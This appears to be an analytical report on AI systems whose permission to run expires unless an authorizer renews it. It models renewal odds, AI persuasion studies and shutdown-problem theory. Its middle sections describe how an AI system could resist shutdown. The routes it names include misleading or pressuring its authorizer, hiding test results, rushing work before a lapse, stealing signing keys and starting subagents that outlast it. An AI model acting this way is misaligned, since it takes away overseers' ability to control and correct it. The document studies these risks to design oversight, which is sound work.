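Samuelson and Zeckhauser define the status quo as doing nothing or keeping to a previous decision. For a pension or a health plan, these usually amount to the same thing. They differ when a permission expires. An authorizer who has signed 20 weekly permissions keeps to her previous decision by signing the next one, and reverses it by doing nothing. The students in their study had to mark an answer even to keep the status quo, so the questionnaire measured attachment to the existing state, not the ease of doing nothing. When a system is already running, that attachment favors renewal. Default-off may therefore have more effect at the first approval, before the system is running, than at the twentieth.

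### Twelve renewals a year

A persuader must win every renewal to keep the system running. Suppose an authorizer approves each of twelve monthly renewals with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that the system runs all year is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.28. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping it running all year, the persuader would need to win each renewal with probability 0.991.

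Some of this effect does not depend on persuasion. If the authorizer always approves but misses one monthly deadline in ten, a system that everyone considers safe also has a 28 percent chance of running all year. An authorizer who reviewed the system every month under default-on would also have twelve chances to stop it, but under default-off a missed review stops it too.

The renewal decisions are probably not independent, since the same person will be reading much the same file. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a persuader who passes the first test raises the authorizer's belief to 0.5, which meets her standard. If nothing new comes to light, she will sign every month after that without further evidence. The chance of winning all twelve renewals is then 60 percent, the same as the chance of winning one, whereas it would be 0.2 percent if the decisions were independent. In this model, the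 later renewals are a real test only if new information arrives that the persuader doesn't control, or if the system changes enough to make the old evidence doubtful.

Most authorizers probably fall between these extremes. If an authorizer repeats last month's answer half the time and otherwise decides afresh, with a 90 percent chance of approving, the system has about a 51 percent chance of running all year.

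A refusal may not be final either. The figure of 0.28 is the chance of running without interruption. A company that can reapply the next month with the same monthly chance of approval will have its system running about 90 percent of the time. The interruptions would still hurt the company, but they wouldn't get rid of a dangerous system.

Repeated renewals also help the persuader, who talks to the same person each time and can learn which arguments convince her, which worries she keeps returning to, and how busy she is at the end of a quarter. The persuader can also ask for a longer permission. Suppose that at each monthly meeting there is a 10 percent chance that she agrees to make the permission annual. The chance that she agrees at least once in a year is 72 percent, and after that the persuader no longer needs to win every month. Getting her to lower the standard or automate the signature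 even once would likewise make later renewals easier.

### Persuading someone to wait, or to act

When an AI system shuts down by default, a persuader who wants it to keep running tries to get the authorizer to renew permission, whereas if it runs by default, the persuader tries to get her to wait before stopping it. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, found that a persuader releases evidence very differently depending on whether the aim is to make someone act or wait.

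In their main example, which resembles default-on, a drug is already on sale and a regulator can recall it at any time. She learns about side effects from patients, and the company can add evidence by running trials, whose results it can't hide. The company wants any recall to happen later than the regulator would choose. If their interests differ strongly, the company runs a trial only when she is about to recall the drug. Each trial either convinces her to recall it or leaves her only just willing to wait. The economists call this "pipetting" information, and it leaves the regulator no better off than if the company had told her nothing. If their interests are closer, the company reveals nothing at first and later reveals everything, which does help her.

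Now suppose the persuader wants an early decision, like a product manager who wants an executive at headquarters to launch a product. The executive knows he will soon be tempted to release more evidence, so she waits for it. Knowing she is waiting, he releases it sooner, which makes waiting even more worthwhile. This continues until he discloses everything, good and bad, at once. In some cases he does worse than if he could provide no evidence.

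A developer seeking renewal under default-off looks more like the product manager. If the result carried over, reversing the default would give the authorizer all of the developer's evidence at the start instead of a little at a time. The inattention formula leaves out this benefit, which would apply even to an authorizer who always pays attention.

The result may not carry over completely. It depends on the persuader being unable to commit to silence. For some values in the model, a persuader who could commit would release one imprecise piece of evidence, chosen to get an immediate decision, and say nothing more. A company might do this by paying a contractor for a single, narrow evaluation. The executive can also wait without much harm, while an authorizer who waits past the deadline cuts off the system's users, which makes it harder to hold out for full disclosure.

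A persuader can also try to turn the renewal decision back into a decision about whether to wait. The company might say that the full evaluation will be ready in two weeks and ask for a short extension until then. In the model, promising to reveal everything later is the best way to persuade a regulator to wait, but the promise is credible only if the persuader's interests are close to the regulator's. An authorizer who keeps granting extensions lets the system run without evidence that meets her standard. The economists suggest that a company can make its promise more credible by having an outside firm run the tests. They predict that the regulator will learn more from such tests, but only after a significant delay.

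Testing also costs money, which affects how much evidence reaches the authorizer. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and an evaluator who decides whether to approve its product. The company gives up if the evidence is so bad that more tests aren't worth the expense. If research costs nothing and nobody minds delay, the simplest version of the model gives the same answer as Kamenica and Gentzkow's. The 60 percent chance of renewal is therefore an upper limit that assumes free tests and unlimited patience. An AI system that could run its own tests cheaply would bring a persuader closer to that limit.

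Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, each of which they match with a period in the history of American drug approval.

- In the early 1900s, a company could present its evidence once and the evaluator could only say yes or no. She approves as soon as the evidence makes approval no worse than rejection.
- Under a 1938 law, passed after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, regulators could ask for more evidence. The evaluator then sets a higher standard, because she benefits from research that the company pays for. The company sees a harder target and gives up sooner.
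- After reforms in 1962, which followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide, regulators could commit to a standard before research began. The evaluator then chooses a somewhat lower standard than under the 1938 arrangement, which persuades the company to do more research. Both sides are better off.

An authorizer who can always ask for one more test is in the 1938 position. She looks strict, but may end up with less evidence than if she had announced her standard beforehand. She can also make the opposite mistake of relaxing her standard too much. In a model by McClellan, which Henry and Ottaviani cite, an evaluator who can adjust her standard as results come in does best by lowering it when the evidence gets worse, so that the company doesn't give up. For an AI system, that would mean easier renewal just when the evidence had begun to look bad.

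Default-off also has a drawback in the model. When research is expensive, every arrangement rejects too many good products because the company abandons research too early. If research is expensive enough, society does better to let the company decide when to ask for approval, even though some bad products get through. The balance depends on how much harm a bad product does, and an AI system that could cause a catastrophe could do far more harm than an ordinary drug. The model also treats approval as final, whereas monthly permission lets the authorizer correct a mistake a month later. But the company then has to pay for evidence up to twelve times a year, so a small developer with a safe product might decide that renewal isn't worth it.

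### How persuasive AI systems are

If the persuader is an AI system, or a company using one, it may be more persuasive than any of the authorizer's colleagues. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

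In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with the control conversations, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

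An authorizer has to move from no to yes, so the results for people who initially opposed the proposal are especially relevant. Of these people, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted AI systems to messages of human length at human speed, they did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims did so less well. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was giving them false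 information, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship with their sense that the partner had lied.

This should worry anyone who expects an authorizer to judge a system by talking to it or by reading a file it wrote. But the participants' conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas an authorizer could take days, ask colleagues to check claims and hear from critics. Knowing more about an issue beforehand reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders only slightly, from 7.0 points for less informed participants to 5.4 for better informed ones.

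The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. Giving away part of a pound is a real act, but far less serious than signing a permission that one might later have to answer for.

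The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, between five and ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This follow-up wasn't preregistered.

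Persuasion that fades is less useful under default-on, where danger may appear on any day and the authorizer's doubts must last until then. Under default-off, the persuader knows the date of the decision and can talk to the authorizer just before it. The authorizer has to believe that the system is safe only while she signs, and she can be persuaded again at the next renewal. The researchers didn't measure how much of the effect remains after a day or a week, which is what matters for a renewal. They also leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

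The experiments have other limits. The participants were paid volunteers who didn't know their partners, while an authorizer might have worked with the same AI system for a year and come to trust it or know its habits. No one argued the other side in the same conversation. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the experiments show what these systems can do when told to, but not whether an AI system would try to influence its own renewal.

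### When someone wants the system off

Under default-off, anyone who wants the system shut down has the easier job. A rival company, a hostile government or a campaigner only has to keep the authorizer from signing, and doesn't need to show that the system is dangerous. They can raise new objections, demand another test, challenge her appointment or fill her week with other urgent business. In the earlier example, cutting her attention from 80 to 50 percent lowers the system's chance of continuing from 0.48 to 0.30.

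A high standard of proof makes it easier for an opponent to block renewal. Suppose the authorizer thinks a system is 95 percent likely to be safe, and an opponent controls the next test. Reversing Kamenica and Gentzkow's reasoning, the opponent wants a test that gives an alarm as often as possible while each alarm still lowers her confidence to her standard or below. If her standard is 0.9, such a test can lead her to refuse renewal half of the time, though the same standard limits a persuader for a doubtful system to a one-in-three chance of success. If her standard is 0.5, the opponent's test can produce a refusal only 10 percent of the time.

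In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a company gives up when the next round of tests costs more than it expects to gain from approval, so an opponent could also win by making the tests more expensive. Each extra requirement that sounds reasonable, such as testing in another language or running a longer trial, would bring the company closer to giving up. The model produces too many refusals even without an opponent, and obstruction would add to that bias.

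Opponents of renewal can also use AI. The systems that out-argued champion debaters were defending positions researchers assigned them, and they could have argued the other side. An opponent could send an authorizer hundreds of plausible objections the day before each deadline. If her standard is 0.9, she would have to rule out most of them before she could sign in good conscience. That could be difficult, since participants in the experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

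Repeated renewals help opponents as well as persuaders. An opponent with a 5 percent chance of blocking each monthly renewal has a 46 percent chance of stopping the system at least once in a year. Even without blocking a renewal, an opponent may gain from the threat, since a person whose signature the company needs can ask for a favor in return each time.

The harm from obstructing a renewal depends on which system shuts down. A company can usually restart a system that lapsed by mistake once someone signs the renewal, but nobody can undo a catastrophe caused by a system that should have stopped. This is a good reason to accept some wrongful shutdowns, though a weaker one when hospitals or network defenders depend on the system.

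Obstruction is also hard to detect. A permission can lapse because the authorizer examined the evidence and refused, because she was ill, or because somebody kept her from reaching the file. Unless she has to record her reasons, the checker shows only a missing signature in all three cases. Under default-on, by contrast, an official who orders a shutdown has to sign the order and can expect a court to ask why.

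## What the AI system itself gains by influencing renewal

An AI system could be among those trying to persuade people to renew its permission to run. Whether it would try depends on its goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this question with simple models of an agent, a system that picks whichever action best serves its goals. The agent in these models only has to behave as if it preferred some outcomes to others and knew that people could shut it down.

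### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, imagines an agent with a shutdown button that people control. Before they decide whether to press it, the agent can do one of three things:

- leave the button alone, in which case it expects people to press it with probability *g*;
- try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to *f*; or
- try to cause the pressing, which raises the probability to *h*.

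These probabilities are the agent's own estimates and could be wrong. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately, and otherwise it keeps running.

Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Such an agent also prefers a higher chance of carrying on, and preventing the press gives it the highest chance. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause the press.

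Five of the conditions describe fairly ordinary decision-making. For instance, the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The remaining condition is more open to dispute. It requires the agent to care only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. The theorem would not cover an agent that strongly disliked manipulating people.

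Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce this dislike. Developers could penalize an agent whenever it blocked someone's access to the button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they had penalized. It could still hide its behavior, make threats or promises, or use misleading arguments to talk people out of pressing the button. Even a general dislike might be too weak to stop the agent when it saw an unusually good opportunity.

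The theorem also wouldn't apply to an agent that didn't care whether anybody pressed the button, but Thornley argues that useful agents will usually care. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, and can always rank two outcomes or call them equal, it can be neutral between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

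Thornley's basic theorem covers tampering that requires no sacrifice, and another of his theorems covers tampering that does. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for more later. If it would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it would also give up today's 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent will give up more to stay on.

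### From a button to a signature

Thornley doesn't discuss renewals, and the derivation that follows is not his. It replaces the pressing of the button with the lapse of a permission. Let *g* be the probability of a lapse if the AI system leaves the authorizer alone, and *f* the probability if it tries to influence her. Let *V* be how much more the system values continuing than shutting down. Influencing her is then worth

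(1 − *f*)*V* − (1 − *g*)*V* = (*g* − *f*)*V*.

If renewal is routine, with *g* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.01, the system gains 0.04*V* by influencing the authorizer. If renewal is strict, with *g* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, it gains 0.4*V*, so its incentive is ten times as large.

The formula is the same whether the system runs or shuts down by default. If it runs by default, *g* is the chance that somebody orders a stop, and the system can lower it by hiding evidence, causing delay or disabling the button. If it shuts down by default, *g* is the chance that nobody signs the renewal, and the system has to get a signature to lower it. Reversing the default therefore changes how the system can avoid shutdown but doesn't remove its motive to do so. It may even strengthen the motive, because *g* then includes the times when the authorizer is too busy to sign.

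Influencing renewal usually takes time or other resources the system could have spent on its task. In *Corrigibility*, the paper that posed the shutdown problem in roughly this form, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) weigh this loss against the added chance of continuing. By the same reasoning, influence that reduces the value of continuing by *c* is worthwhile when *c* is less than *V*(*g* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

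| Type of renewal | *g* | *f* | Gain if influence is free | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04*V* | 4% of *V* |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4*V* | 44% of *V* |
| Strict, with an authorizer who is hard to influence | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05*V* | 9% of *V* |

In the last row, the authorizer refuses as often as in the row above, but the system can do little to change her mind, so its gain is close to what it would be under routine renewal. A strict authorizer gives the system a strong incentive to influence renewal only if she is also easy to sway.

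The tenfold difference also depends on *V* being the same in both cases. This fits a system whose only project will finish next week if this renewal is granted. A system with an open-ended goal would also consider later renewals. If each week of running is worth 1 and every renewal carries the same risk of a lapse, continuing is worth 1/*g* on average, or 20 weeks under routine renewal and 2 under strict renewal. Influencing the authorizer once is then worth 0.8 weeks in both cases (0.04 × 20 and 0.4 × 2). Strict renewal makes influence more useful because each decision is more doubtful, but it also shortens the time the system can expect to run.

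Some of the influence covered by the formula is harmless, such as a reminder that the permission expires on Monday, which lowers the chance of a lapse. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra care to ensure that another agent it builds will obey shutdown commands, which helps convince people that the first agent is safe. But a careful authorizer is most likely to refuse systems that look dangerous, so *g* is highest for those systems and they have the most to gain from misleading her.

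### Needing people and needing their approval

Supporters of default-off can argue that it makes an AI system depend on living, willing humans. If a system killed or locked out everyone who could shut it down, it could keep running under default-on, but under default-off its permission to run would expire with nobody left to renew it.

Some arguments for AI catastrophe rely on AI systems trying to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity, but notes that it would follow if agents saw complete disempowerment as necessary to prevent shutdown. A working dead-man's switch has a real advantage here, because disempowering everyone would cause the shutdown unless the system had also obtained the signing key.

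The switch also doesn't depend on the system's willingness to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) compares voluntary and forced shutdown in a simple game where one AI system in ten has an error in its goals that can make it pursue something harmful. If the system can choose whether to follow a shutdown instruction, the faulty one ignores it, and people lose on average whatever they do. If the instruction forces the system to shut down, people can gain on average. But they lose again if the system can avoid the point in the game where they can stop it.

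An AI system could get around a dead-man's switch by obtaining the authorizer's approval, without keeping her safe or winning her goodwill. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. He points out that the system could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the explosives instead went off unless the person kept holding the button down, the system would destroy itself by disabling the person, but controlling the person would be even more useful to it.

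An authorizer's signature is just as valid if she signs under threat, or if she signs willingly because the system has deceived her. If renewal requires signatures from any three of five people, the system may need only three of them alive, and could do without the two most skeptical. Shutdown by default still narrows the system's options, since it has to work through a few known people or steal their keys.

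### Agents designed not to resist

Several researchers have tried to design agents with no incentive to influence shutdown. They mostly considered shutdown buttons, so we can only infer how their agents would behave under a permission that expires.

Soares and colleagues consider an agent that pursues its normal goal until someone presses a shutdown button, and then scores points for shutting down. If the score for shutting down is too low, the agent will resist. If it is too high, the agent will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by deliberately doing harm to alarm its programmers. Armstrong's utility indifference sets the score so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. If continuing is worth 100 points to the agent, a lapse is also worth 100. *V* is then zero, and so is the gain from influencing the authorizer, however strict she is.

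With an expiring permission, developers would have to update that score at every renewal. If continuing became worth 120 points while a lapse still earned 100, *V* would be 20 and the system would again have a motive to influence renewal.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the switch. In one of Carey's games, such an agent accepts shutdown when avoiding it would leave the agent slightly worse off, but avoids shutdown when doing so would leave it slightly better off, for example because it can reuse the button's hardware. By the same logic, it might take over the checker's computer for the extra capacity. It would also have no reason to give the agents it builds the same expiry.

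Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that a utility-indifferent agent in effect plans as though no shutdown instruction could come. Under an expiring permission, it might begin moving a large database an hour before the deadline. They also discuss a refinement called causal indifference, in which the agent prepares for both shutdown and continued operation but ignores its influence on which one occurs. This agent would save its work and avoid building agents that wouldn't shut down, but it would still have no incentive to ensure the authorizer was properly informed.

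Carey and Everitt propose a standard of their own, shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- *Obedience.* The agent shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- *Vigilance.* The agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she should expect to be better off without it.
- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down would not be expected to leave the human worse off than some neutral baseline.

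They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions leaves people, in expectation, no worse off than this baseline. With a dead-man's switch, the checker enforces obedience, except by any other agents that the system has started. Shutting down by default also helps with vigilance, because vigilance allows a human to stop the agent more often than necessary. The vigilance condition is therefore met if permission lapses because nobody looked at the file, but it may not be met if someone signs the renewal without looking.

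Carey and Everitt added a caution requirement because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never want to shut it down. Shutdown by default does nothing to ensure caution. If a hospital could not function without an AI system, the system could be renewed every time without lying to anyone. A cautious agent would have to work in a way that let people or a weaker model take over.

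Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The standard applies to a particular agent with a particular human, so if the authorizer were replaced, the agent would have to be assessed again. An agent that meets the standard is also hard to build, because Carey and Everitt's algorithm for producing one requires knowledge of what the human really values. They acknowledge that a system with this knowledge would need instructions much less.

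Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather find five facts than four in a one-week run, but it has no preference between a one-week run and a two-week run. It therefore has no *V* for strict renewal to multiply.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid games with a button that made the game longer. The agents learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer games, and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

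Suppose such an agent would need an hour to mislead the authorizer. Whether it runs for one week or two, it gets more done by spending that hour on its task, so it should not mislead her. But if misleading her took no time or other resources, an agent that chose at random between a shorter and a longer run might do it about half the time. The agent would also have no reason to remind her of a deadline that everyone wanted her to meet.

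Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. In one example, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects both coins, while the trained agent does so only about half the time. The loss grows without limit as the longer game contains more coins. He argues that people often want an agent to prefer a longer run because it can do more good in the extra time.

Conitzer goes further with his shutdown safety valve, an agent whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. It sits inside two nested software enclosures, with an off-switch in the space between them. The builders make the outer enclosure as strong as possible, but the inner one only strong enough that an agent able to escape it would worry them. An agent too weak to escape the inner enclosure does the useful work, while one that can escape reaches the switch and shuts itself off. The builders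 could also make visiting a certain website shut the agent down, so that an agent with unrestricted internet access would immediately go there.

If this agent's permission expired by default, the agent would try to persuade the authorizer not to renew it, because *V* is negative. It could also get itself shut down by distracting her until the deadline or waiting for her to forget, and neither requires the abilities that the safety valve is meant to detect. It would have reason to exaggerate its dangers to her rather than hide them. Conitzer also suggests promising the agent shutdown in return for doing a reasonable job. An expiry date would be a simple way to keep that promise, but a company that renewed the agent because it had worked well would break it.

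### Before the term ends

A strict authorizer gives an agent on a weekly permission a reason to rush its work before the permission might lapse. Suppose the agent can finish a rushed version of a project this week, worth 6 points, or a careful version next week, worth 10, and unfinished work is worth nothing. If the chance of a lapse is 5 percent, the careful version is worth 9.5 points on average, so the agent takes its time. If the chance is 50 percent, the careful version is worth only 5, so the agent rushes. If the project changes a hospital's software, the rushed version might do more harm than letting the agent run for another week.

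A system that behaves well to win renewals also loses that reason to behave well once it expects a refusal. Advance notice of a lapse, which helps customers prepare, would also let the system know that good behavior could no longer win it a renewal. The T + G limit restricts how long the system runs, but not how much it does in that time.

An agent could also act through something that outlasts it, such as another AI system, a program on someone else's computer, or a person it has persuaded to continue its work. Soares and colleagues therefore require that an agent create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only when its subagents have stopped too. A checker can enforce these conditions only on the machines it controls.

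Conitzer's agent shows that wanting to stop is not enough to prevent this behavior. He worries that it might first make major changes in the world so that its shutdown plan could not fail, or start other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off. An agent that had learned in training to always complete every objective might also postpone shutdown until it had finished the secondary one. He would tell the agent to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, but admits this is hard to specify precisely.

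A utility-indifferent agent wouldn't hurry before a renewal deadline, because it plans as though renewal were certain. It would therefore leave work half done if its permission lapsed. An agent with preferences only between runs of the same length might still hurry, since it cares how much it achieves in a run that ends at the deadline.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown is weaker than it looks. He disputes the claim that it is hard to design capable agents that would accept shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Most of his objections are also relevant to ordinary renewals.

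Staying on may help an AI system achieve many individual goals, but a system can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Whether it resists shutdown depends on all its goals and how it weighs them, so the usual argument that staying on is useful for many goals doesn't settle the question.

Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. The request is also evidence, since people who urgently want an agent off may know that continuing would be disastrous. After such a request, an agent that cared about human wishes would no longer be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button, so Thornley's theorem would not apply.

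In a separate argument, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that every set of goals that fits an agent's training is equally likely, and conclude that most agents would avoid shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad replies that training shapes behavior in unfamiliar situations. For example, someone who has learned not to steal probably won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one.

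Experiments have found that some current AI models don't always comply with shutdown. Thorstad accepts this but gives four reasons for caution about the most thorough of these studies. It was a single study of a single task, and the task involved no significant harm. Most of the resistance that persisted after explicit instructions to allow shutdown came from one of the thirteen models. When other researchers gave three leading models clearer instructions, the resistance disappeared.

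Thorstad's point about requests applies less strongly to a dead-man's switch, because permission may lapse without anyone asking the system to stop. An agent that learns only that no signature has arrived has little evidence that continuing would be dangerous. It would also try to influence the authorizer before she decided, when nobody had yet asked it to stop. If he is right about requests, an authorizer who wants a system to stop should refuse explicitly and explain why, rather than let the deadline pass.

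Influencing a renewal is also a smaller wrong than causing a catastrophe. Thorstad may be right that an imperfect agent would stop short of catastrophe when people urgently warned it, but the same agent might still leave an embarrassing test result out of its renewal file.

His objections are strongest against designs that make every agent less useful, such as equal-length preferences. Protecting the authorizer from influence doesn't require weakening the agent. It would be worth doing even if no AI system ever tried to influence her, because the sales manager might still try to.

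## How often renewal is refused: the record of expiring laws and licenses

The last two sections used the chance of refusal as a variable in a formula. Governments have attached end dates to laws, licenses and emergency powers for decades, so there are records of how often authorizers have refused to renew them. None of these records covers AI, because the certificates that expire under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act have not yet come up for renewal.

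The table compares seven regimes by who must act, what happens if they don't, how many renewals have failed, and what happens when the review runs late. With a license, either the holder or the authorizer can fail to act, and many laws treat the two failures in opposite ways.

| Regime | Who must act | If they do nothing | Renewals refused or lapsed | If the review is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
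| US national emergencies | The president, every year | The emergency ends | About 5 lapses, against some 800 renewals | The law requires only a notice from the president |
| US power reactor licenses | The owner applies, then the regulator decides | Without an application, the license ends | No refusals; 96 reactors renewed at least once | The reactor keeps running if the owner applied in time |
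| EU pesticide approvals | A manufacturer applies, then the EU decides | Without an application, the approval ends | Some, including two widely used pesticides in 2020 | The EU extends the approval |
| US federal computer systems | A senior official at the agency | The authorization expires, but the system often keeps running | No government-wide count | The system runs without authorization |
| Texas state agencies | The legislature, usually every 12 years | The agency closes | About 40 abolished outright, about 50 merged | The legislature postpones the date |
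| Section 702 surveillance | Congress, every few years | The law expires, but existing court approvals continue | One lapse, in June 2026 | Congress passes short extensions |
| US patents | The owner, by paying a fee | The patent expires | About half lapse before their full term | Six months' grace, with a surcharge |

### Emergencies renewed every year

A US president who declares a national emergency gains powers that the law otherwise withholds. In the 1970s a Senate committee identified 470 such powers that Congress had granted during past crises and never taken back, according to The Conference Board's *National Emergencies*. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the existing emergencies and made new ones expire on their anniversary unless the president gives notice in the preceding 90 days that they will continue. Presidents cite this rule in their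 renewal messages to Congress, such as the one in Congress.wiki's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026).

The oldest U.S. national emergency still in force dates from November 14, 1979, when Jimmy Carter responded to the seizure of American hostages in Iran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The latest renewal, in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), is the 47th. Its one-sentence justification is that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. Earlier presidents gave the same reason in almost the same words.

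The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. About 50 were still in force, though the status of a few is unclear. Presidents have renewed emergencies roughly 800 times, counting one renewal for each anniversary an emergency survived. Only five emergencies appear to have ended because a president let the renewal deadline pass, including the one for the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Another of the five concerned Russian uranium, and the president had already replaced it with a new emergency that had the same practical effect.

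Presidents have ended about 30 others by order, sometimes because a new emergency replaced the old one. Even counting those, about 95 percent of emergencies continue from one year to the next. The total has therefore grown. The Congressional Research Service found 30 in force in February 2019 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019), and by June 2025 The Conference Board put the number at 52.

The president both decides whether to renew the emergency and uses its powers, so the authorizer and the persuader in the earlier formulas are the same person. Renewal takes a one-page notice, and nobody has to examine any evidence. The energy emergency that President Trump declared on his first day back in office has helped federal agencies keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews. Trump extended it in January 2026 without further explanation (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

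As a check on the president, the 1976 act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty. The act also let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature until a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that impossible. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to override a veto, as Diamond explains. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency at the southern border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

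According to the Brennan Center, a separate emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018. The 2017 renewal notice had gone out early, in January, and the next did not follow until March 2018. Nothing stopped automatically when the deadline passed, as with an expired EU certificate, and presidents have kept renewing the emergency since.

### Reactor licenses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American power reactors for 40 years and can renew each license for up to 20 more. By 2025 it had given 96 reactors a first renewal and seven of them a second, which allows those seven to run for up to 80 years. It has never refused a power reactor's renewal application after completing its review.

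This record is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than the record on emergencies, because renewal is a small part of how the NRC controls reactors. In fiscal year 2024, its staff spent about 5,960 hours on inspection and assessment for each operating reactor. If inspectors find a serious problem, the NRC can order a shutdown without waiting for a license to expire. The narrower renewal review concentrates on whether the owner can manage the aging of long-lived parts, such as the reactor vessel, and on the environmental effects of running longer.

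The NRC has once taken back time it had already granted. In 2022 it concluded that its 2013 general environmental study did not support second renewals. It ordered that, until its staff had redone the analysis, the licenses for the Turkey Point and Peach Bottom plants would expire at the end of their first renewals, the NRC reported. The reactors did not have to stop, because their first renewals still had about a decade to run.

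The NRC has recently made its reviews quicker. It says that under a "tiered approach" set up in 2024, staff adjust how closely they look based on the risks and the findings of earlier reviews, and that they have tried this at two plants in Illinois. It makes sense not to repeat work on reactor parts that have aged as expected, but earlier reviews would be a poorer guide to an AI system, which can change far more in a year than a reactor vessel does in twenty.

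### When a late review extends the permission

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 558(c)), if the holder of a federal license for a continuing activity files a proper renewal application on time, the license does not expire until the agency makes its final decision. This is fair to the holder, who can't control how fast the agency works, but it means that a license designed to expire by default continues by default once the holder applies.

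For reactors, "on time" means at least five years before the license ends. An owner who misses that deadline may have to shut the plant down while the review continues, according to an archived NRC fact sheet.

Indian Point 2, a reactor on the Hudson River north of New York City, shows how long the extra time can last. Its owner, Entergy, applied to renew the license in 2007, and the original license reached its end date in September 2013. New York State and environmental groups fought the renewal, and the NRC did not issue a new license until September 2018, so the reactor ran for almost five years past the original end date. It closed in April 2020 under a settlement between the state and Entergy. In the formula for how long a system can run after approval stops, T was 40 years and G was almost five, which nobody could have known in advance.

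The rule also means that opponents no longer gain from delay, as they do under a strict default-off. At Indian Point, objections in the license review only prolonged the period in which the reactor ran without a decision. The state had more leverage through its own powers, such as control over the water permits the plant needed. License holders, meanwhile, have little reason to answer the agency's questions quickly.

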